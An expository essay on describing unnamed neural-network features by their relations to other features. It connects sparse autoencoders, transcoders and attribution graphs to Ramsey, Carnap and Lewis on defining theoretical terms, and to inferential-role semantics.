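# Describing a Neural Network Feature by Its Relations to Other Features

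## Network features and why some have no name

A feature of a neural network is a direction or unit inside the network that is active on some inputs and inactive on others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, extract millions of features from large language models. They usually give each one a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequence", but many features are hard to label. Researchers can also describe such a feature by its relations to other features: which ones excite it, which ones it excites, which ones tend to be active alongside it, and which broader or narrower features it belongs with.

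### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a preprocessing step cuts it into pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or sometimes less than one character. The small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) receives the Arabic letter ث as two tokens. The network first looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table called the token embedding.

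The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token position at a time. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum is high enough. Both parts read the running vector at each position and add their results to it instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A component in an early layer can directly affect a much later one because what it adds stays in the stream. After the last layer, a second table, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

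Most individual neurons are poor units to label because they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, or dimensions in its vectors, by giving each feature its own combination of them. This works because most features are rare, so few are active at once and their combinations rarely interfere with each other. In the same model, the neuron that best tracks Arabic script responds to several non-English languages, which can share a neuron because a passage is rarely in two of them at once.

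Superposition is not the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in a way that rules it out, and the neurons were still mixed. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.7, which is lower, so training favors the mixed neuron.

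### Dictionaries of features

To get at the features behind the neurons, researchers train a second, smaller network on the activations of the first. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild an activation vector *x* from a few active features at a time. It has two steps:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(x - b) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + W_d\, f(x)$$

The encoder, in the upper line, scores every feature, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. Each row of $W_e$ is one feature's encoder vector, the direction used to compute that feature's score. The decoder, in the lower line, adds up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its feature's activity. Each column is one feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt vector when it is active. The vectors $b$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets. Training penalises the error in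 the rebuilt vector and the total feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token.

The full set of features that one such network learns is its dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

SAE features are hard to link to one another because each is typically a combination of many neurons, and every neuron in the MLP between two features has its own nonlinearity to account for. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way around this called the transcoder. It has the same two steps as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and learns to imitate the MLP's output. Its features stand in for the whole MLP, so on a given text, with attention held fixed, one feature's effect on another's input is a simple multiplication.

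In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of layer 5's output therefore sums contributions from features in layers 1 to 5. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, reports that letting features write to several layers makes the resulting diagrams of the computation much simpler.

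The stand-in is still an approximation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, describes a more specific problem in a toy model with known workings. Cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links that gave the same outputs, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. If it holds up, the neighbors a feature appears to have will depend partly on the type of dictionary it came from.

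### How a feature gets its name

The standard way to interpret a feature is to run the network over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. A person or another language model then looks for what those passages have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the interpretation then rests on a set of examples rather than on the direction itself.

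The Arabic-script feature from Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary shows how well the method can work. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The latter share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. When the feature fires, it raises the model's scores for Arabic tokens, and when the researchers subtracted it from the computation, the model's predictions on Arabic text got worse. The dictionary learned from activations alone, with no information about their effects on the output, so the match between the inputs that activate this feature and what it does to the output is evidence for the label.

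Even the label "Arabic script" leaves something out. The feature is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, exactly where another Arabic script feature fires. When a letter spans two tokens, it fires only on the last, and a third feature fires on the first. The label is true of all three features. They differ in how they divide the tokens among them, which is a fact about their relations. This label was also easier to check because a script is a fixed set of characters that a program can detect. Bricken and colleagues chose their showcase features for that reason, and say that a theme such as fantasy games would be hard to score in the same way.

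In larger models, Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest features to label were those near the input, which fire on particular tokens, and those near the output, which promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. The researchers labeled these using the contexts in which each one fires, the tokens it promotes and, informally, its connections to other features.

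### Features that have no name

Sometimes the examples have no common theme. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that fires on "Michael Jordan" and more strongly on the word "synergy". Better training does not necessarily remove such cases. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe how SAEs that rebuild their input accurately from few features often fail to learn interpretable ones.

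Other features may have a theme for which people have no word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and treats human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. Zhang and colleagues cite two similar arguments: Hewitt and colleagues (2025) hold that machines have concepts that human vocabulary cannot name, and Cammarata (2026) holds that seemingly mixed neurons often detect one coherent pattern. Zhang and colleagues themselves propose treating every concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a feature then form a concept by definition, and calling the feature mixed means only that this set covers several of the sets for which people have words, such as tigers and cars in their example.

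This definition makes the mismatch with human vocabulary measurable, but it does not separate a coherent but unfamiliar pattern from a jumble, since a jumble also qualifies as a concept. Reading the examples does not separate them either, because both look like a list of unrelated passages.

A third kind of feature has a clear function but no topic. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found that it works out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths. The last-digit path includes features that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They connect features for the two numbers to features for sums ending in 5.

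The network needs such an intermediate feature because a feature's score is a sum of separate parts, one from each number. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" fired on 1+4 and on 2+3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1+3 and 2+4, whose scores add up to the same total as before. At least one of those scores must then be positive, so the feature would fire on a wrong sum. The network therefore cannot get from the numbers to their sum in one step. The researchers labeled the intermediate feature "_6 + _9", which is more a description of what it combines than a name.

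### What "monosemantic" can mean

Interpretability researchers call a feature monosemantic if it has a single meaning, and for years they have treated this as the mark of a good dictionary. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the word covers at least five criteria:

- the feature fires on a coherent set of inputs;
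- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description in ordinary language fits its behavior;
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation;
- nobody can split it into smaller components.

The same feature can pass some of these tests and fail others, so a dictionary that does well in one paper would not necessarily do well in another. Standards also vary among other papers from 2026. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the detector sense, in which a unit's activation reliably corresponds to a specific pattern of meaning. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare how units activate across concepts, which is also a test of detection. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) requires that a feature not mix unrelated concepts, and treats whether several features duplicate one concept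 as a separate question. Mencattini and colleagues define the term simply as "highly interpretable".

According to the conference paper, some of the criteria give only inconclusive evidence that a feature is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a feature easy for people to understand. Two are constitutive, meaning they define what it is to be monosemantic. The feature must map onto a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and breaking it down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

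This proposal about how to use a word has a drawback. Researchers seldom know a model's causal variables in advance, since finding them is the purpose of the research, and they have to choose the level of detail themselves. But the proposal is right to separate a feature's causal role from its topic. The "_6 + _9" features have a causal role that a researcher can state exactly, but no topic. Other features have a clear topic that doesn't describe their role on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer model with the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. Their examples would suggest a label like "digital", but on this prompt only the word's first letter mattered,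 and all three features fed the same later features.

### Descriptions by relation

A relational description of a feature states only its relations to other features and to tokens. It can therefore exist where a label does not, and it bears most directly on the causal role. Researchers draw on relations of several kinds:

- Relations to tokens: which input tokens excite the feature, and which output tokens it makes more or less likely.
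- Relations by weight: how strongly the feature's decoder vector drives the encoder vector of a later feature. Researchers call this number a virtual weight, and it is the same whatever the text.
- Co-activation: which other features are active on the same token or passage.
- Splitting and hierarchy: which broader feature in a small dictionary gives way to this one and its siblings in a larger dictionary.
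- Attribution on a prompt: how much each feature contributed to the activity of another while the network processed one particular text. A drawing of all these contributions is an attribution graph.

A relational description of the "_6 + _9" feature might be that it receives input from a feature for numbers ending in 6 and a feature for numbers ending in 9, and sends output to features for sums ending in 5. This description still relies on the neighbors' labels. A stricter version would describe the neighbors by their own relations, then do the same for the neighbors' neighbors, and so on. It would stop only at anchors, which are items a researcher can identify independently, such as the token "36" in the prompt.

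## Defining an unnamed thing by its role in a theory

Describing a feature by its neighbors looks circular when the neighbors have no names either. If X is the feature that excites Z, and Z is the feature that X excites, a reader who knows neither learns very little. Philosophers of science had the same trouble with terms like "electron" and "charge", because the laws that explain one term contain the other. Frank Ramsey found a way to handle this in *Theories* (1929). Rudolf Carnap adopted his method, and David Lewis later turned it into a procedure for writing explicit definitions.

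The following network is invented, and small enough to write out in full. It reads one of two input tokens, "#" or "grass". It has three features, X, Y and Z, for which nobody has a name. It scores two output tokens, "green" and "00FF00", the web code for pure green. An interpreter has worked out eight links:

- "#" raises X by 2, and "grass" raises Y by 2.
- X raises Z by 1, and Y raises Z by 1.
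- X raises "00FF00" by 1.5, and Y raises "green" by 1.5.
- Z raises "00FF00" by 0.5, and Z raises "green" by 0.5.

"Raises by 2" means each unit of activity at one end of the link adds 2 at the other. A token that is present counts as one unit. Nothing below depends on guessing what such a network is for.

### Old terms and new terms

These eight claims, joined by "and", are the interpreter's theory. The next step is to sort its vocabulary. Ramsey treated a theory as a language for discussing certain facts, and he called the vocabulary that comes with those facts the primary system. The theorist adds a secondary system of new terms, states axioms about them, and writes a dictionary that connects the two vocabularies.

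Ramsey's own example is a person who sees blue, red or nothing, feels their eyes open and shut, and takes steps forward and backward. In the theory, this person moves around a ring of three places. One place is always blue, one alternates between blue and red, and one changes color by an unknown law. The person's location and the colors of the places belong to the secondary system. In the dictionary, "I see blue now" is equivalent to "I am now at some place, that place is now blue, and my eyes are open".

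Carnap drew the line between the primary and secondary systems roughly between what people can observe and what they can't, and he admitted that it was not sharp. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, drew it by whether a term predates the theory. A new term is one that the theory introduces. An old term is any other term that people already understood, whether or not it refers to something observable. Understanding a term here means being able to use it, even if one can't analyze it.

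In the invented network, the new terms are "X", "Y" and "Z". The old terms are the numbers, the logical words, the relation "raises … by" and the names of the four tokens, which later serve as fixed reference points.

### The Ramsey sentence

Now replace each new term with a variable. Writing $a \xrightarrow{w} b$ for "*a* raises *b* by *w*", the theory becomes a formula with three blanks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
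T[x,y,z] \;=\;\; & (\text{\#} \xrightarrow{2} x) \wedge (\text{grass} \xrightarrow{2} y) \wedge (x \xrightarrow{1} z) \wedge (y \xrightarrow{1} z) \\
\wedge\; & (x \xrightarrow{1.5} \text{00FF00}) \wedge (y \xrightarrow{1.5} \text{green}) \\
\wedge\; & (z \xrightarrow{0.5} \text{00FF00}) \wedge (z \xrightarrow{0.5} \text{green})
\end{aligned}
$$

Lewis calls any set of things that makes the formula true, when they fill the blanks in order, a realization of the theory. To assert that there is at least one realization is to assert the Ramsey sentence:

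$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\;\, T[x,y,z]$$

In words, there are three things such that "#" raises the first by 2, "grass" raises the second by 2, the first and second each raise the third by 1, and so on through the list. This statement no longer uses the names X, Y and Z.

Removing the names loses very little. Suppose the eight links are the only ones, and effects multiply along a path and add up across paths. On the input "#", X and Z then both have activity 2. The score of "00FF00" rises by 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and the score of "green" by 2 × 0.5 = 1. On "grass", "00FF00" rises by 1 and "green" by 4. These predictions contain only tokens and numbers, and they follow from the Ramsey sentence just as they follow from the original theory, provided the extra assumptions go inside the scope of the quantifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*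 (2013) states the general proposition that a sentence in the old vocabulary follows from the theory if and only if it follows from the Ramsey sentence.

Everything said about the unnamed thing must fall within the scope of a single "there is something". The separate sentences "there is something that '#' raises by 2" and "there is something that raises '00FF00' by 1.5" are both true of the invented network, but they leave open whether the same thing fits both descriptions. Ramsey compared the sentences of a theory to those of a story that begins "Once upon a time". Such sentences have no complete meaning on their own, and people can reason about the characters as if they were real, as long as they don't mix up two stories.

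Ramsey also asked whether a theorist could explicitly define each new term using the old ones. He found that this is always possible for a finite set of facts, because the theorist can list every combination of primary facts that the theory allows and write a definition for each. But the definitions are long and largely arbitrary. For instance, nobody knows the law for the third place, so the theorist would have to make one up, such as that the place is red whenever nobody has seen it blue. If someone later discovered the real law, the made-up law would turn out wrong and the meaning of the whole theory would change. With the existential form, the theorist would only have to add an axiom. Ramsey concluded that a theory does not need explicit definitions and is easier to extend without them.

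### Carnap's conditional

Scientists still want to use the names, though, and the Ramsey sentence does not contain them. Carnap restored them with a conditional, now known as the Carnap sentence. For the invented network it is:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\; T[x,y,z] \;\rightarrow\; T[X,Y,Z]$$

If any three things fit the pattern, then X, Y and Z do. Together, the Ramsey sentence and this conditional imply the original theory.

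Carnap wanted to separate what a theory claims about the world from what is true only because of what its words mean. He assigned all the factual content to the Ramsey sentence. The conditional has no consequences in the old vocabulary except logical truths, so he could treat it as a rule of meaning. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, which prints a lecture he gave at Santa Barbara, quotes his earlier worry that only trivial truths of logic would count as true by meaning in a theoretical language.

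Under this rule, if several sets of things fit the pattern, X, Y and Z name the members of one of those sets, but nothing determines which. Carnap accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1961 he wrote definitions with a symbol that David Hilbert had introduced for indefinite descriptions. The expression $\varepsilon x\,\varphi(x)$ stands for some object that satisfies $\varphi$, so Carnap's X is *a* thing that plays the part.

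### Lewis's definitions

Lewis held that a theorist who introduces new names also commits to the theory having exactly one realization, so that each name refers to the one thing that plays its role. He argued that people seem to understand the terms of a true theory without choosing arbitrarily among things that could play their roles.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) illustrates this with a detective in a country house who reconstructs a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired, that X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they learn what the names mean from the story alone. X, for example, is by definition whoever fills a certain role in the story. If the listeners then find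 out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must deduce that X is Plum.

For the network, the definition of X is:

$$X = \iota x\;\exists y\,\exists z\;\forall x'\,\forall y'\,\forall z'\,\Big(T[x',y',z'] \leftrightarrow (x'=x \wedge y'=y \wedge z'=z)\Big)$$

The symbol ι means "the one and only". The part that begins with ∀ is true when *x*, *y* and *z*, in that order, fit the pattern and no other triple does. So X is the first member of the only triple that realizes the theory. To define Y or Z, the interpreter moves the ι to *y* or *z* and leaves the rest unchanged.

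The definition picks out a feature here because only one way of filling the blanks satisfies the formula. With three features there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to fill them, since the formula allows the same feature to be used more than once. "#" raises only one feature by 2, so *x* has to be X. In the same way, *y* has to be Y because of "grass", and the only feature that either of them raises by 1 is Z, which fills the last blank.

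The definitions of X, Y and Z are not circular. The definition of X has variables in place of the names Y and Z, and every other symbol in it is an old term. The other two definitions work the same way, so a reader can understand all three at once without knowing any of them beforehand.

Philosophers still disagree about whether these formulas count as definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, George Bealer denied in 1978 that they do, and Balcarras (2026) agrees with him but defends Lewis's approach with some qualifications. David Papineau found it counterintuitive that Lewis turns every new term into a name, even terms for relations and quantities such as force. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because features are already things that a researcher can number and list, so naming them is natural.

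### When nothing fits, or several things do

Suppose the interpreter has made a small mistake, and the true strength of the link from "#" to X is 1.9. No triple of features now satisfies all eight claims. Under the strict rule, either all of a theory's new terms name something or none do, so X, Y and Z all name nothing, even though every claim that doesn't mention X's input was correct. Lewis compares a term like X to "the moon of Venus". Venus has no moon, but the phrase still has a meaning, because people know what it would name if Venus had one. His example of a real theoretical term that turned out to name nothing is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things.

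Lewis did not want a small error in a theory to leave its terms naming nothing. If a detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 when the true time was 11:37, the listeners still know who Y is. The terms should then name the members of the nearest near-realization, the set of things that comes closest to fitting the theory, as long as one set is closer than all the others and close enough. Lewis admitted that nearness is hard to analyze, but his 1972 paper also describes a simple way to tolerate some errors, which is to require that most of the theory's claims hold instead of all of them.

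In the invented network, "most" might mean at least seven of the eight. With the link at 1.9, the triple X, Y, Z satisfies seven claims. The next-best triple, which uses Y for both *x* and *y*, satisfies six, so the names keep their reference. If the interpreter had required only six, both triples would have passed and the names would have lost their reference again, this time because there were too many candidates. Lewis had noticed in 1970 that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things and more likely to fit none.

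Several candidates can also fit the theory when it contains no mistake. Suppose the network has a fourth feature, W, that the interpreter has overlooked. "#" raises W by 2, W raises Z by 1, and W raises "00FF00" by 1.5. All eight claims about X, Y and Z are still true, but they are also true with W in place of X. Lewis holds that such a theory is false and that its new terms name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

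This verdict is strict, since Y and Z are the same features in both triples, but Lewis applies it to overlapping cases too. In his detective story, if Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit and so do Green, Peacock and Scarlet, he says that even Y names nothing, although Peacock fills its place both times. An interpreter could adopt a laxer rule and let a term keep its reference when every realization has the same thing in that term's place. Then only X would fail to refer, and the interpreter would know which term was still ambiguous.

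The better remedy is to find out more about the features' links. If a third input token, say "&", raises W but not X, the interpreter can add the claim that "&" does not raise X, and W no longer fits the description. Lewis's example of a theory about hormones also needs negative facts. The theory introduces names for unknown substances that certain cells secrete and that control certain reactions. Biochemists can later match each name to a chemical formula, but to rule out rival candidates they have to know, for example, that a given gland secretes nothing else. If W and X had identical links to everything in the network, no further claim about links could distinguish them.

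Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope that a theory has a single realization, and he knew of nothing in the way they propose theories to suggest otherwise. Multiple realizations are a greater concern for features, because a dictionary can contain several with largely overlapping roles, like the three "Digital" features in the acronym example.

### What an interpreter gains

The method works for any number of features. An interpreter with a thousand unnamed features can write one theory with a variable for each feature and get a thousand definitions, none of which depends on another. Lewis held that a new term defined this way is as well understood as the old terms, and that if the theory is true, the things its new terms name exist.

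The theory can contain more than links. Lewis applied this method mainly to the mind. He proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone accepts about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily responses cause one another, and defining each mental state by its place among them. Stimuli and responses are the old terms here, as input and output tokens are in the invented network. He also allowed platitudes that are not about causes, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". An interpreter could similarly include a claim that one feature is a narrower version of another, or that two features tend to be active together.

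In another of Lewis's examples, which is closer to the case of neural network features, someone explains a machine by laws of the form "when the machine is in state A and receives this input, it goes into state B and produces that output". The names of the states are new terms. Later an engineer works out the machine's internal structure completely. If exactly one set of mechanical states obeys the laws, it follows that those are the states the terms refer to, and nobody has to propose the match as a separate hypothesis.

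A definition by role describes a neural network feature X without using its number, in terms that would still apply if someone retrained the dictionary and all the numbers changed. An interpreter doesn't need the definition to find X, because the network's internal structure is open to inspection and each feature already has a number in a file. The definition would also apply to a second network, where a different direction in a different layer might fill the role. Lewis allowed for this in the case of minds, where the states that play the role of pain might differ between species or even between people.

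### What the method assumes

The theory has to be true, or close to it. Links that an interpreter copies from a transcoder are certain to be true of the transcoder, but they may not be true of the language model, which the transcoder only approximates. X may therefore name something in the transcoder that has no counterpart in the original model.

The theory also has to be complete enough to rule out other candidates, but a more complete theory is harder to read. Lewis's definition of X contains the entire theory. For three features that is one line of symbols, but for a dictionary of millions it would be every link among them, and no one could read it. In practice an interpreter has to cut the theory down to a neighborhood of the feature. For X in the invented network a single claim would be enough, since only one feature fits the description "the feature that '#' raises by 2".

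That shortcut raises what Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls the main puzzle about theoretical definitions, which is that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. For example, raising "00FF00" by 1.5 could be part of what X is, or it could be something the interpreter found out about X. If it is part of the definition, X cannot lack that link, and a corrected measurement might show that there was no such thing as X. Otherwise, the correction would only change what we believe about X. The eight claims are all written in the same way, and nothing about the network itself marks some of them as definitional.

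The puzzle returns each time the theory changes. Lewis considered two policies. Under one, a term always takes its definition from the current version of the theory, so its meaning shifts slightly with each revision, usually without anyone noticing. Under the other, the term keeps the meaning it had when it was introduced, and it names the same thing as long as the corrected theory describes a near-realization of the original. He thought either policy was defensible, though both had drawbacks, and left the choice open. An interpreter who revises a list of links every month would have to choose, or at least say which version of the list a description relies on.

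The last assumption is that some terms already have a meaning. These must include the relation "raises … by" as well as the names of the tokens, and the relation must keep its meaning even between two unnamed features. Lewis called old terms of this kind "mixed", because they apply both to familiar things and to the ones that the theory introduces. In 1967 John Winnie proved that no scientific theory has a unique realization, but his proof allows the meaning of a mixed term to vary from one realization to another where it applies to the new things. Lewis replied that the proof was sound but that he saw no reason to allow this variation. If "raises" also became a variable, the Ramsey sentence would be far easier to satisfy, which is the root of an objection by the mathematician Max Newman. In the invented network, "raises" can stay fixed because it stands for a number that a researcher can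 read off or measure.

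## Inferential role and whether a network edge is an inference

Lewis's method defines a term by its place in a theory. Inferential-role semantics, also called conceptual-role semantics, is a family of theories that similarly explain an expression's meaning by the inferences that lead to it and from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of the concept "vixen". To have this concept is to be prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen".

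A network feature also has things that lead to it and things it leads to, and a drawing of the network shows these links as edges between nodes. A description of a feature's relations would give its meaning if the edges were inferences. If they are only causes, the description covers what the feature does and leaves open whether it means anything.

### Moves into, within and out of a language

In the 1950s the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game, and distinguished three kinds of transition. In a language-entry transition, a person responds to the world with language, as when someone looks at a ripe tomato and thinks "that's red". In an intra-language move, the person passes from one sentence to another, for example from "that's red" to "that's colored". In a language-exit transition, a sentence leads to an action, as when someone thinks "I shall now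 step back" and steps back. Only the intra-language moves are inferences, but the entries and exits connect them to what people perceive and do.

Logical words are the easiest case for an inferential-role theory. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a mental symbol AND stands for "and" if a thinker who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept P AND Q, and a thinker who accepts P AND Q goes on to accept each part.

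Theorists disagree about what it means to be "prepared" to infer something. The Internet Encyclopedia counts Ned Block and Gilbert Harman among the naturalists, who describe inference in causal terms, and Robert Brandom among the normativists, for whom the inferences that matter are those a speaker ought to make. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment. On his account, other speakers keep track of each person's commitments, including consequences that the person has not noticed.

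### Roles in the head and roles that reach the world

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) sets out a causal version of the theory. Block assumes that people think in internal sentences, which he writes in capitals. The conceptual role of an expression is its causal role in the reasoning and deliberation that connect the senses to behavior. Suppose a thinker has the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" provided that the sentence has the right effects. Together with FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. Together with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT and to block FELIX IS A CAT.

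Block's conceptual roles include only what happens inside a person, so they can't determine what a word refers to. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story, the liquid in a distant planet's lakes looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth reason in the same way with the word "water", yet one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Block therefore divides meaning into two factors, the conceptual role in the head and a separate factor for reference and truth.

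This also lets Block answer an objection by Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that a procedure for finding the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo" in a library book has nothing to do with Napoleon. Block agrees that a role alone does not determine what a sentence is about, and says the second factor does.

Harman uses only one factor, a role that extends into the world. On his account, a concept is the concept *red* partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and those in his own theory "short-armed". He objects that an astronaut from Earth might land in a lake of XYZ and radio home that he is surrounded by water. At that moment the word's role connects it to XYZ, which would make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, so he has to appeal to what the astronaut normally uses the word for. Block suspects that enough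 additions of this kind would turn the outer part of a long-armed role into an ordinary theory of reference, and that the dispute would then be about terminology.

For a language model that works only with text, a short-armed description of a feature starts from input tokens and ends at output tokens. A long-armed description would also include the people who wrote the training text and the things they were writing about. In the invented network, the short-armed description of X ends at the token "00FF00". A long-armed description could add that browsers display this code as green.

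### Reading a network as a set of moves

The rest of the invented network fits Sellars's scheme fairly well. The link from "#" to X is an entry, the link from X to Z is an internal move, and the links from Z to "00FF00" and "green" are exits. Links that lower a feature's activity correspond to inferences that rule out a claim, as FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL rules out FELIX IS A CAT. Inferences connect whole claims, so the counterpart of a claim has to be a feature's activity at a particular token. An interpreter could read that activity as a claim about the token or its context.

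The analogy is weaker at the network's input and output. An input token is already a piece of language, so a text model does nothing like looking at a tomato. When the model generates text, each output token also becomes part of the next input, whereas a person who steps back has done something outside language.

Within one pass through a transformer, effects between features also run in only one direction, from earlier layers to later ones. In the arithmetic example, the features for the two numbers jointly excite the "_6 + _9" feature, much as accepting P and accepting Q leads to accepting P AND Q. The rule for "and" also requires the step from P AND Q back to P, but the combined feature can't excite the two features that produced it. A later layer might contain another feature for "one number ends in 6" that the combined feature excites, but an interpreter would have to find it and show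 that it plays the same role as the earlier one.

A causal-role theorist does not have to count every effect as part of a meaning. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines conceptual role as total causal role, "abstractly described", and compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining. An interpreter would need a similar criterion for edges, perhaps that an edge affects which token the model predicts. A single prompt would not be enough to apply this criterion, because Block also includes the effects that a thought would have had in other circumstances. An edge that does nothing on one text can therefore still belong to the role.

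### Causes and reasons

An inference can be correct or incorrect. Someone who concludes from "x is a vixen" that x is a reptile has made a mistake, even if they always reason that way. A network edge describes how strongly one thing affects another, and no strength is by itself a mistake.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment showing that a feature can cause an answer without representing any reason for it. Anthropic researchers found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they artificially amplified it, the model answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's by naming the bridge.

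Normativists also appeal to logical concepts, which Brandom (2018), following Sellars, counts among those that let people talk about what they are doing when they say things. With "if", a speaker can state an inference as a claim that others can challenge. A network edge, however, operates without anyone having endorsed it.

One reply is to assign contents to the features first. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that has the causal effects) from its content (what the state represents). Edges connect vehicles, whereas inferences connect contents. Once an interpreter knows that a feature represents "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", an edge to "the sum ends in 5" is correct and an edge to "the sum ends in 4" would be an error. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits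 determine which digit lights up, and arithmetic determines whether that digit is right.

This reply doesn't help with a feature that nobody can name. The edges are supposed to supply that feature's content, so the interpreter can't use the content to judge the edges. Block's theory faces the same restriction, because describing roles in terms of meanings would defeat the theory's purpose. He calls describing roles in other terms daunting, though no more so than the task facing rival theories such as the causal theory of reference.

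He also leaves open whether roles should follow ideal reasoning or how people actually reason. Ideal reasoning can be far from human practice. Harman calculated that someone who updated degrees of belief by the rules of probability would need to keep track of a billion conditional probabilities for thirty pieces of evidence. But if actual reasoning sets the standard, the role of a word might have to include common fallacies, such as the gambler's belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

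A better reply bases a standard of correctness on a system's history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the classical versions, evolution gives the state its function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning, when feedback stabilizes successful behavior. Training plausibly gives a network such a history. By that standard, an edge that regularly makes predictions worse is a defect, although it is as much a cause as any other edge. Sellars also allowed that a learner's moves could be trained habits, but he thought the trainers had to know the rules.

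Training's standard is success at predicting text, which is different from truth. If the gambler's fallacy is common in the training text, edges that reproduce it will help the network predict that text. Beckmann and Queloz accept this pragmatic standard and hold that a feature is tested by the predictions it leads to. Brandom would presumably want more, since a network can predict what speakers will say without being answerable for it.

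An interpreter can therefore describe a feature by its causal roles without settling this dispute. But the claim that a feature means what some English word means depends on which standard of correctness applies, so anyone who makes that claim has to settle the dispute.

### If every connection counts

Causal roles raise their own problem if all of a feature's links contribute to its meaning and two features have the same meaning only if they have the same role. Weakening Z's link to "green" in the invented network from 0.5 to 0.4 changes Z's role. X's role includes exciting Z, so it changes too, and so does Y's. In a large network, where every feature has some path of links to most others, one small adjustment would change nearly all the meanings.

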